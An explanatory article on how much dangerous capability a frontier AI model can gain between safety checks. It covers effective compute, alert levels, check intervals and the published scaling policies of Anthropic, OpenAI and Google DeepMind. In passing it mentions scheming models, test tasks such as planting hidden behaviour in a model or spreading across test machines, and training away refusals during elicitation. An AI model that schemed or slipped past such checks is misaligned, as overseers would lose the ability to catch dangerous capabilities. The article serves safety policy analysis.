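# How much capability a frontier AI model can gain between two safety checks

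## Why a danger threshold can be crossed between two checks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers run capability checks, which are rounds of tests for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers run these checks at intervals and keep training the model in between, so a model that appeared safe at its latest check can become dangerous before the next one.

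METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies write down how they would handle such risks, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its first policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies included rules on when or how often to test.

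### From pre-training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training.

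In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it picks up a great deal of general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has had little practice in carrying out tasks for a user, so the developer provides that practice in post-training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Some rewards reflect human preferences, and others come from problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they often keep fine-tuning it after release.

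According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer who tested only the base model, however thoroughly, would miss much of what the finished model can do.

At various points in a training run, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights, called a model snapshot (engineers say "checkpoint"). Each snapshot is a working model that staff can load and test while the run continues, and a thief who copied it could use it too. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for letting outsiders examine these intermediate snapshots. It says that testing only the final snapshot will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims.

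### What a threshold demands and how a check tests for it

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds, which METR quotes, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thresholds for cyberattacks and for automating AI research are also common. The safeguards include security to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights and restrictions to keep users from misusing the model.

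The deadline for safeguards depends on the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A company that cannot supply the safeguards is supposed to stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds and matching safeguards in advance and to be prepared to pause. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

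Nobody can measure directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so testers choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and set a pass mark. The first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, by Anthropic (2023), covered, among other dangers, a model that could copy itself, gather resources and survive on the open internet. The tests were simpler precursors, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model or writing a program that spreads across a small test network of poorly protected machines. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once, because Anthropic expected that a model succeeding 10% of the time could easily be improved to succeed far more often. A model that passed half of the tasks reached the threshold.

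The same policy counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, or if further post-training costing less than 1% of the total training budget could make it dangerous. A model that refused dangerous requests could still meet this definition, because Anthropic assumed that anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove the refusals by fine-tuning within that 1%. The definition therefore depended on the model's underlying ability, which can be present in a snapshot months before there is a product.

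### Why developers do not test all the time

If checks took no time or effort, a developer could test every snapshot and stop the run as soon as one crossed a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that ensuring a model is never trained past a threshold "is a difficult task", and gave reasons. Developers train models in discrete sizes, committing to one large run at a time, and the next model may be a big step up from the last. Testing in the middle of a run takes effort. A serious test can also take a long time because it will probably require special fine-tuning.

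A snapshot from the middle of pre-training has not been through the stages that teach a model to follow instructions or operate a computer. It will probably fail the tasks above, and testers will learn little from the failure about what the same weights could do after a few weeks of post-training. Testers therefore have to do some of that post-training themselves. They also have to train away the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, or a refusal will look like an inability. This work to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a check without it produces low scores that are falsely reassuring. Anthropic warned that even with elicitation, performance partway through a run may not rise in proportion to the computation spent, so a mid-run score is an uncertain guide to the final one.

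For tests like these, computing is less of a constraint than skilled people and calendar time. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 per attempt, so five tasks with ten tries each would cost about $50,000 at most, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading system from scratch. But someone has to read the transcripts of failed attempts and work out whether the model lacked the ability or got stuck in a loop that a better set-up would have prevented.

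Anthropic (2026), on its web page of policy changes, reports that one round of checks in the first year finished three days late because the teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. The company then lengthened the interval between checks to avoid rushed work. This loosened the policy in one sense, but a hurried check can miss a capability that a slower one would have found, so more frequent testing is safer only if the quality holds up.

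Simple automated tests partly solve this problem. Anthropic planned to run these first, starting with something like a multiple-choice exam, and to move on to the slow, expensive tests only if the model did well. OpenAI had a further reason to want tests it could run more often. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it had begun to improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Screening saves work only until models routinely pass the simple tests, after which every check needs the slow ones again.

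### A 90-day run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and checks it on days 30 and 60. The tests produce a single score, which starts at zero and rises by 2.5 points a day, and the capability threshold is 100. (Real scores do not rise this steadily.) On day 30 the model scores 75 and training continues. It reaches 100 on day 40, but nobody notices until the check on day 60, when the score is 150.

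For 20 days, then, the developer holds a model that its own rules class as dangerous, under safeguards meant for a weaker one. If the threshold is like OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, the company fails to meet its own standard throughout that time. With a "High" threshold, the gap matters less if the model is checked again before release. But someone who stole the weights on day 50 would have the dangerous model under either threshold.

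Now let the developer set the alarm lower, at 70. The model and the days of testing stay the same.

| Day | Score | Alarm at 100 | Alarm at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (check) | 75 | No alarm | Alarm, 10 days before the crossing |
| 40 (no check) | 100 | The model crosses the threshold unnoticed | The developer has paused, or has used the 10 days to prepare safeguards |
| 60 (check) | 150 | Alarm, 20 days after the crossing | Any further training has taken place under the stronger safeguards |

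The lower mark of 70 is the alert level, a test result below the capability threshold that triggers a response. The safety buffer is the distance from the alert level to the threshold, which is 30 points here. Developers have often stated it as a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The check interval is the 30 days between tests, though a developer can also measure it in effective compute. Overshoot is how far the model has passed the threshold when a check detects the crossing. With the alarm at 100, the overshoot is 50 points, or 20 days of training.

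Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their first policies on this idea. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "early warning evaluations" that would alert Google DeepMind when a model was approaching a threshold, and promised to run them often enough to have notice before the model reached it. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level that worried it; the 50% pass mark on the autonomy tasks was one alert level. It also aimed for a buffer somewhat larger than the check interval, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

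That extra room is needed because checks take time. If a check in the example takes a week, the day-30 alarm arrives on day 37, leaving three days of warning instead of ten. Without an alert level, the crossing on day 40 goes undetected until day 67, when the day-60 check finishes.

An alert level can also fail outright. If it is set at 80, the day-30 score of 75 doesn't trigger it. The model crosses the threshold ten days later, and the developer finds out on day 60, just as it would have without an alert level. A 20-point buffer was too small for a model that gains 75 points between checks, and a 30-point buffer worked only because a check happened to fall in the 12 days the model took to get from 70 to 100.

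Anthropic's 2023 rules covered the case where a model had already passed a threshold during training. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior figures including the chief executive would meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. The company would then conduct a post-mortem and change the policy, perhaps to require more frequent checks. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

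In practice, the day a model crosses a threshold is usually unknown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. That finding, together with a separate security incident, also led it to slow its scaling, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The account gives no date for the crossing, if there was one, so an outsider can only guess when it happened.

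To avoid the 20 unnoticed days, a developer has to decide how often to check and how much margin to leave, and find out how much a model can gain between checks. Checking more often allows a smaller margin. In the example, checking twice as often would halve the gain between checks. That gain depends on how fast models improve, which the developer can measure but cannot simply choose. It also has the least public evidence behind it of the three figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated, and companies publish few results from inside a training run. So gains from one released model to the next often have to serve as a proxy for gains from one snapshot to the next.

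## Effective compute, the unit in which the gap is measured

A developer needs a unit to measure how much a model has gained since its last check. The simplest candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2.6 million times as many.

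A count of operations misses improvements in method. If engineers find a way to train a better model on the same chips in the same time, the new model is closer to a danger threshold although the count has not moved. Effective compute includes such improvements. It is the training compute that an older, fixed method would have needed to reach the new model's performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives it as a product:

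effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs only a third of the compute for the same result, the efficiency gain is 3, and a run with that method counts as a run three times its size. Heim and Koessler point out that the result is always relative. A figure such as "4x" means little without a reference model and a measure of performance.

### How Anthropic and Google defined it

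In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed to track this through the growth of the model's capabilities, for example by the cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Testers calculate the loss by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

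Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025, changed the definition. A K-fold increase in effective compute now meant that a pre-trained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation no longer counted towards the multiple, and Anthropic tracked them in calendar time because it had no metric for them. It called how to measure effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept.

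Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, describes effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so a developer who uses six times the compute and increases both equally can increase each by a factor of √6. That is about 2.45, close to the upper end of Google's estimate.

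Neither company published the curve or the test data behind its multiple. The same new model could be rated 4x based on its loss on general text and 6x based on its coding scores, so Google's 6x interval was not necessarily larger than Anthropic's 4x interval.

### Reading a multiple off a scaling law

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to earlier training runs to link compute with performance. For loss, the usual form is a power law:

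L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. A is the extra loss of a run with one unit of compute, and α determines how fast this extra loss shrinks as compute grows. Solving for C turns a measured loss back into compute:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Suppose a developer's old method follows this curve with E = 1, A = 1 and α = 0.1 (values chosen for easy arithmetic). The developer then finds a new method that reaches any given loss with a third of the compute.

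| Training run | Training compute | Loss | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, baseline | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| New method, a third of the compute | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Old method, four times the compute | 4 | 1.87 | 4 |
| New method, four times the compute | 4 | 1.78 | 12 |

To get the last figure, the developer measures a loss of 1.78, subtracts the floor of 1 to leave 0.78, and raises 1/0.78 to the tenth power, which gives 12. The run used 4 units of compute, so the efficiency gain is 3.

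A twelvefold increase in effective compute has lowered the loss by only 11%, so a small error in the measured loss causes a much larger error in the estimate of effective compute. A loss of 1.79 would imply a 10.6-fold increase, and a loss of 1.77 would imply a 13.6-fold increase. An error in the fitted curve would shift every estimate taken from it.

The example also assumes that the new method saves two thirds of the compute at every scale, but the savings from real improvements often vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain,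 but that scale is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A developer who measures an efficiency gain in small trial runs may therefore get a different one in the full-sized run.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can take the place of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score to training compute:

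score = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k is how fast the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. At the average k of 0.168, quadrupling effective compute adds 0.23 to the score. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

### How fast effective compute grows

Because effective compute is a product, the yearly growth of training compute and the yearly gain in efficiency multiply.

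According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x). Its figure for AI models since 2010 is similar, at 4.4x a year. Developers have achieved this growth with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4x a year, but that runs longer than about nine months probably make no economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and everything else stayed the same, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

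The gain in efficiency is much harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope k within families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They then used this slope to calculate b for frontier models, which rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by the slope, 0.168, and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers need about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before to reach the same score. The full range was 1x to 50x, largely because the slope is uncertain. It is based on three families of four models each, and one family, LLaMA 3.1, gave a far higher rate than the others for reasons the researchers could not explain.

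In the central estimates, training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 6x, so effective compute grows 30x a year, or about a third every month. If training compute grows 5x, the range of estimates for efficiency gives a total between 5x and 250x a year.

The same paper allows a rough check. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, which at a slope of 0.168 is equivalent to a 26x annual increase in effective compute. The two results agree partly because they share data and a slope. With the slopes of individual model families, the estimate ranges from about 16x to about 100x.

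Anthropic used a different method to reach a similar total. In version 2.2 of its policy, it multiplied 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for algorithmic efficiency and an informal estimate of 3x for post-training to get about 35x a year for 2018 to 2024. It used this rate to define a threshold for automated AI research. A model would need stronger safeguards if it caused effective compute to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years, or roughly 1,000x.

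Yearly averages can also hide a change of pace. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's growth rate to change once, it changed in April 2024, from 0.35 points a year to 0.69. At a slope of 0.168, that means growth in effective compute rose from about 8x a year to about 60x. The increase fell just short of the doubling they required before calling it an acceleration, and it partly reflects reasoning models, whose gains come from more than training compute. Still, a developer planning its checks around 30x a year could be using too low a figure.

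### Why the estimates of efficiency disagree

Older estimates were lower. A 2024 paper by Ho and others put the efficiency gain at about 3x a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x.

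Later in 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least compute any model had used to reach a given capability fell by 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x.

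| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | About 3x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) | Frontier models, by benchmark scores |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16x to 60x | Catching up with existing capabilities, including post-training |
| Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | One researcher's best guess for all training |

The catch-up rate is probably the wrong rate for setting check intervals. A developer catching up can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A frontier developer approaching a new danger threshold has no stronger model to learn from.

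The estimates for frontier models have weaknesses too. Most come from public data on models that differ in many ways at once, and they often assume that every company has equally good methods at a given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that the 2024 paper makes this assumption and that actual growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimates. Epoch AI also notes that none of the estimates it collected fully captures improvements in post-training.

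Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency is questionable because the two are not independent. If a method saves more compute in larger runs, scaling up raises measured efficiency even without a new invention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers at the University of Chicago concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. A slowdown in training compute could therefore slow efficiency gains too, reducing combined growth by more than the compute slowdown alone would.

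### Whether equal multiples mean equal gains in danger

A rule such as "check at every 4x" treats each quadrupling of compute as a similar step towards danger. That holds if the dangerous capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The capability score of Ho and colleagues appears to rise this way within a model family, but the evidence is thin because each family has only four models. The score is also an average over many tests, which can hide sudden jumps in success on a single task. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off in choosing the measure. Loss changes smoothly with compute but may be a poor guide to real-world effects, while tests of specific capabilities measure the risk more directly but have less predictable results.

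A better method can also change the slope k, though Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for this. If a new method raises k, a 4x increase in effective compute brings a larger gain in capability than it did with the old method, and a safety buffer based on past runs would be too small.

Dangerous capabilities also don't all grow at the same rate. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. Their score predicts results on most benchmarks fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Only one of their 38 benchmarks, Cybench, deals with hacking, and none tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

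Anthropic's plan to weight datasets by their relevance to its thresholds would help, but an average can still understate the growth of the fastest-growing capability. Suppose a model has gained 8x in coding and 2x in biology since its last check. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain is 4x. The rule requires a check at that point, but the coding gain is already twice the intended limit. Separate multiples for each danger would avoid this, but would require more tests and a baseline curve for each danger.

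### Comparing an unfinished snapshot with a finished model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered the case where a model required stronger security than was in place. Anthropic would then monitor new models during pre-training and pause training if one reached "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least 1x the effective compute of the model that required the stronger security. This comparison works only if the same scale applies to partly trained and finished models.

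Scaling laws usually describe finished runs, and snapshots taken partway through a run tend to perform worse than the curve predicts for the compute spent on them. One reason is that developers often gradually shrink the weight updates towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss, and earlier snapshots lack that improvement. Another is that a large model halfway through its run has seen little data for its size, so a smaller model that had completed its training on the same compute might well have a lower loss.

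In the earlier example, suppose the new model has used 4 units of compute but is only partway through a longer run, and its loss is 1.82 instead of 1.78. The formula gives an effective compute of about 7, whereas a finished run of the same size would have 12. The staff would believe they had much more room than they did. The error is also temporary, so the loss may fall quickly near the end of training with little added compute.

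A more cautious method is to count compute. Staff can multiply the operations spent so far by the efficiency gain measured in smaller, finished runs with the same recipe. In the example, this gives 12 regardless of the snapshot's current loss, although the efficiency gain may change with scale.

Neither reading includes the post-training still to come. In 2023, Anthropic relied on the safety buffer to cover whatever its testers' fine-tuning of a snapshot left out. It expected that, as it learned more, it would adjust task difficulty to suit an unfinished model. For more dangerous models, it thought it might switch to the full fine-tuning process at every check, which would make the snapshot much more comparable to a finished model.

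### What outsiders cannot measure

A developer can calculate effective compute because it knows its own training compute, has older runs to fit a curve to, and can test any snapshot. Developers of closed models in 2026 don't release the weights or training details, so outsiders generally have only test results for the finished product. Epoch AI notes that a model's training compute is often unknown, and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend.

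Outsiders can still estimate the gain from one released model to the next, as a proxy for the gain between snapshots. Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 a score of 2.28 and its successor o3 a score of 2.51, both at their high settings. At the average slope, the 0.23 difference equals about a 4x increase in effective compute. The slopes of individual model families give a range of 3x to 7x. All of these slopes come from Meta's openly released models, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they apply to o1 and o3, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

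Better disclosure would narrow the range, but developers have a commercial reason not to disclose more. Heim and Koessler observe that publishing effective compute next to training compute would reveal how far a company's methods had advanced. They therefore considered the measure best suited to a company's internal use and advised regulators against relying on it for now. Outsiders cannot verify a developer's claim that it tested its model at 4x.

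## How often to check: multiples of compute and months

A developer can set its check interval as a multiple of effective compute, a number of months, or both. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published such an interval. All three have since rewritten their policies, so the figures are no longer current, but they are specific enough to show how such a rule works in practice.

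### The first three rules

Anthropic set the first schedule for these checks in September 2023. It committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months. The three-month checks were meant to detect gains from improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools used with a model.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller multiple. OpenAI would test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a summary in which OpenAI also promised to run these tests "during training runs". OpenAI set no interval in months for the tests, but its Preparedness team had to report on risks to the leadership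 and board every month.

In May 2024, Google chose the widest interval of the three, with checks at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It was also the most tentative, because it was only "aiming" to test this often and planned to have the framework in place by early 2025.

None of the three companies explained its multiple. Anthropic gave a reason for making its 6x safety buffer larger than its 4x interval, but not for choosing 4x. Google only translated 6x into a rough increase in model size. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that all three companies credited, gave no figure. It listed how often to run the tests among the many details that people still had to work out.

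That the three numbers are fairly close together is weak evidence that the right number is between 2 and 6, because the companies were working from the same proposal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Outside reviewers did not settle which number is right. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared Anthropic's policy with UK government guidance and called its monitoring during training "decently strong". They described the 4x and three-month rules without asking whether other numbers would have been better.

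### How many months a multiple takes

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of G^(t/12). Setting this equal to the multiple k and solving for t gives the time until the next check:

t = 12 × ln(k) / ln(G)

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and the efficiency of training methods grows 3x, the older of the estimates above. G is then 15, and a 4x increase takes 12 × 1.386 / 2.708, or 6.1 months. With the newer central estimate of 6x for efficiency, G is 30 and the same increase takes 4.9 months. The last column uses 60x, the approximate pace since April 2024 according to the benchmark scores.

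| Interval | Growth of 15x a year | Growth of 30x a year | Growth of 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 2.0 months |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 4.1 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 months | 6.3 months | 5.3 months |

The growth rate is very uncertain, but the interval between checks depends on the logarithm of that rate, so the interval varies much less. Doubling the rate from 15x to 30x a year shortens each interval by only about a fifth. Across the full range of estimates, from 5x to 250x a year, the time for a 4x increase falls from 10.3 months to 3.0.

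The formula also gives the growth in effective compute between checks scheduled by calendar. In three months, effective compute grows 2.0x at the slowest rate in the table, 2.3x at the middle rate and 2.8x at the fastest. Anthropic's three-month check would therefore usually have come due before its 4x check. The two would come due together only if effective compute grew 4x every three months, or 256x a year.

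When progress speeds up, a rule in multiples requires more frequent checks, which keeps the gain between them constant. A rule in months keeps the workload constant but lets the gain grow, from 2.0x to 2.8x in the example, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

A calendar rule also covers a series of small increases in compute. Suppose a developer tests a model and then releases three more, each with 1.5x the effective compute of the one before. The third has 3.4x the effective compute of the tested model, so a 4x rule requires no check on any of them. If effective compute grows 15x a year, these releases would come about 1.8 months apart, and a three-month rule would require a check before the second one.

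All of these times are based on the average pace from one model to the next, which only approximates the pace inside a training run. Developers gather chips and better methods for months, then use them all in one large run, so a model in training can gain far more in three months than the yearly average suggests. The 4x rule mattered most during such runs.

### A 90-day run that ends at 16x

Take a developer that trains a new model for 90 days and ends with 16 times the effective compute of its last tested model. The run uses the same chips and the same method throughout, so effective compute rises by an equal amount each day:

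effective compute on day d = 16 × d / 90

The new model matches the old one's compute after 5.6 days. It reaches 2x that amount on day 11.25, 4x on day 22.5, 8x on day 45 and 16x on day 90.

| Rule | Days on which a check is due | Longest stretch without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2x | 11.25, 22.5, 45 and 90 | 45 days |
| Every 4x | 22.5 and 90 | 67.5 days |
| Every 6x | 33.75 | 56.25 days, up to the end of the run |

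Under the 4x rule, three quarters of the run falls between the last two checks, because the checks are spaced by multiples of compute while the chips add compute in equal daily amounts. Getting from 1x to 4x takes 3 units of compute, or about 17 days. Getting from 4x to 16x takes 12 units, or 67.5 days. Under a kx rule, each interval is k times as long as the one before. If the run ends on a check, the last interval takes up 1 − 1/k of the run, which is half for a 2x rule and three quarters for a 4x rule.

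The 6x rule also doesn't, by itself, require a check of the finished model. After the check on day 33.75, the next is due at 36x, which this run never reaches, so the finished model has 2.7 times the effective compute of the snapshot that staff last tested. A developer would presumably test the finished model anyway before releasing it.

How much the long last interval matters depends on what the developer is worried about. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the model gains as much in the 17 days from 1x to 4x as in the 67.5 days from 4x to 16x, so checking at each fourfold increase divides the gain equally. But in the second period, a thief has four times as long to steal an untested snapshot, and staff have four times as long to rely on it in their work.

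Suppose the model crosses a capability threshold on day 30, at 5.3x effective compute, and the tests have no alert level below the threshold. Under the 2x rule, a check detects the crossing on day 45, 15 days late, when effective compute is 1.5x what it was at the crossing. Under the 4x rule, a check detects it on day 90, 60 days late, when effective compute is 3x what it was at the crossing. In this example, doubling the number of checks halves the compute overshoot and cuts the delay by three quarters.

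Anthropic's three-month rule would not have helped here. The three months start again at the check on day 22.5, so the next check is due around day 113, after the run has finished. The rule could help in a longer run. If the developer spread the same run over 180 days, the 4x checks would fall on days 45 and 180, and the three-month rule would require another around day 136, when the model is at 12x.

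It was unclear whether Anthropic meant the three-month rule to apply during training. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked what would happen if three months passed before a model in training reached the 4x threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues understood both the 4x rule and the three-month rule to apply during training and fine-tuning, and the policy's wording supports that reading. But Anthropic said the three-month rule was for monitoring fine-tuning and tools, which fits a finished model better.

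The example also assumes that staff know the effective compute of each snapshot. If they estimate it from the loss, an unfinished snapshot will probably appear weaker than a finished model trained on the same compute. If the estimate is 40% too low, the 4x check would move from day 22.5 to day 37.5. Staff can avoid this delay by scheduling checks by the compute spent, adjusted for the efficiency of the method.

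### Checking more often as capability rises

Anthropic expected that its 4x interval might become too wide. In 2023, it wrote that higher levels of risk "may warrant more frequent and rigorous evaluation" and gave a check at every 2x as an example. The argument is that a model near a more serious threshold can do more harm if it crosses unnoticed, so the developer should tolerate less overshoot. Moving from 4x to 2x doubles the number of checks, which is worth the extra work if an unnoticed crossing could lead to a catastrophe.

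Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, argued that developers should test more often as a training run uses more compute, with intervals that shrink exponentially after 10²² operations. He observed that developers sometimes tested early in training, or at a steady or even decreasing frequency. He worried mainly about a sudden, unpredicted jump in capability, which is most dangerous when the model is already close to or beyond the best existing one.

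Hillebrandt didn't say how fast the intervals should shrink. If each were half as long as the last, the 90-day run could have checks on days 45, 67.5, 78.75 and 84.4. This reverses the 2x schedule, putting the longest wait first. It would be a poor schedule by itself, because the model reaches 8x before anyone tests it. But Hillebrandt wanted the frequency to rise before the new model approached the performance of the last frontier model, which happens on day 5.6 of this run. Testing would then be close to its highest frequency for almost the whole run, and only automated tests could keep up.

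His fixed numbers are now out of date. He proposed that nobody train past 10²⁶ operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times that. A run of Grok 4's size spread evenly over 90 days would pass 10²² operations in under three minutes. A developer could keep the principle by scheduling checks relative to the compute or performance of its last tested model.

Hillebrandt also proposed a check at the start of a run. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset would first train a model on far less compute than the last frontier model used, perhaps 10¹⁹ operations, then pause and test it. If this small model were much better than the frontier model, larger jumps would probably follow and the developer could stop. Few methods would trigger a stop, because the small model has had so much less training. Comparing it with an older model of the same size would reveal smaller improvements.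 Even then, a small trial could miss a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM.

Developers also have to choose what to measure during the run. Loss is easy to test, and according to Hillebrandt some developers already tracked it, while few seemed to test capabilities. He warned that loss improves early and capabilities can follow later, so a model may look unremarkable on capability tests until well into the run. He wanted automated tests of both, and for training to stop automatically if the results showed a jump or suggested that the model would end up far beyond the frontier. He also noted that a sudden change in scores might mean the model had been performing below its real ability.

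### What a check costs

Anthropic gave one indication of how long a thorough check takes. Before deploying a model at the next risk level up, it expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to get dangerous help from the model. If that meant 60 hours on each of two topics, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, one expert would need three working weeks. Two experts could halve that, but Anthropic wanted world-class specialists, who are hard to find at short notice. The model would be tested with its safeguards in place, so this is only a rough guide to how long a check during training would take.

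The compute needed for checks is easier to bound. Suppose a developer spent 1% of the training budget on each check, which is the limit for post-training in Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model. In the 90-day run, the 4x rule would then use 2% of the budget and the 2x rule 4%. Checking at every 10% increase in effective compute would take 29 checks between 1x and 16x, or 29% of the budget. Each check would take less than a day on the training chips, since that is 1% of a 90-day run.

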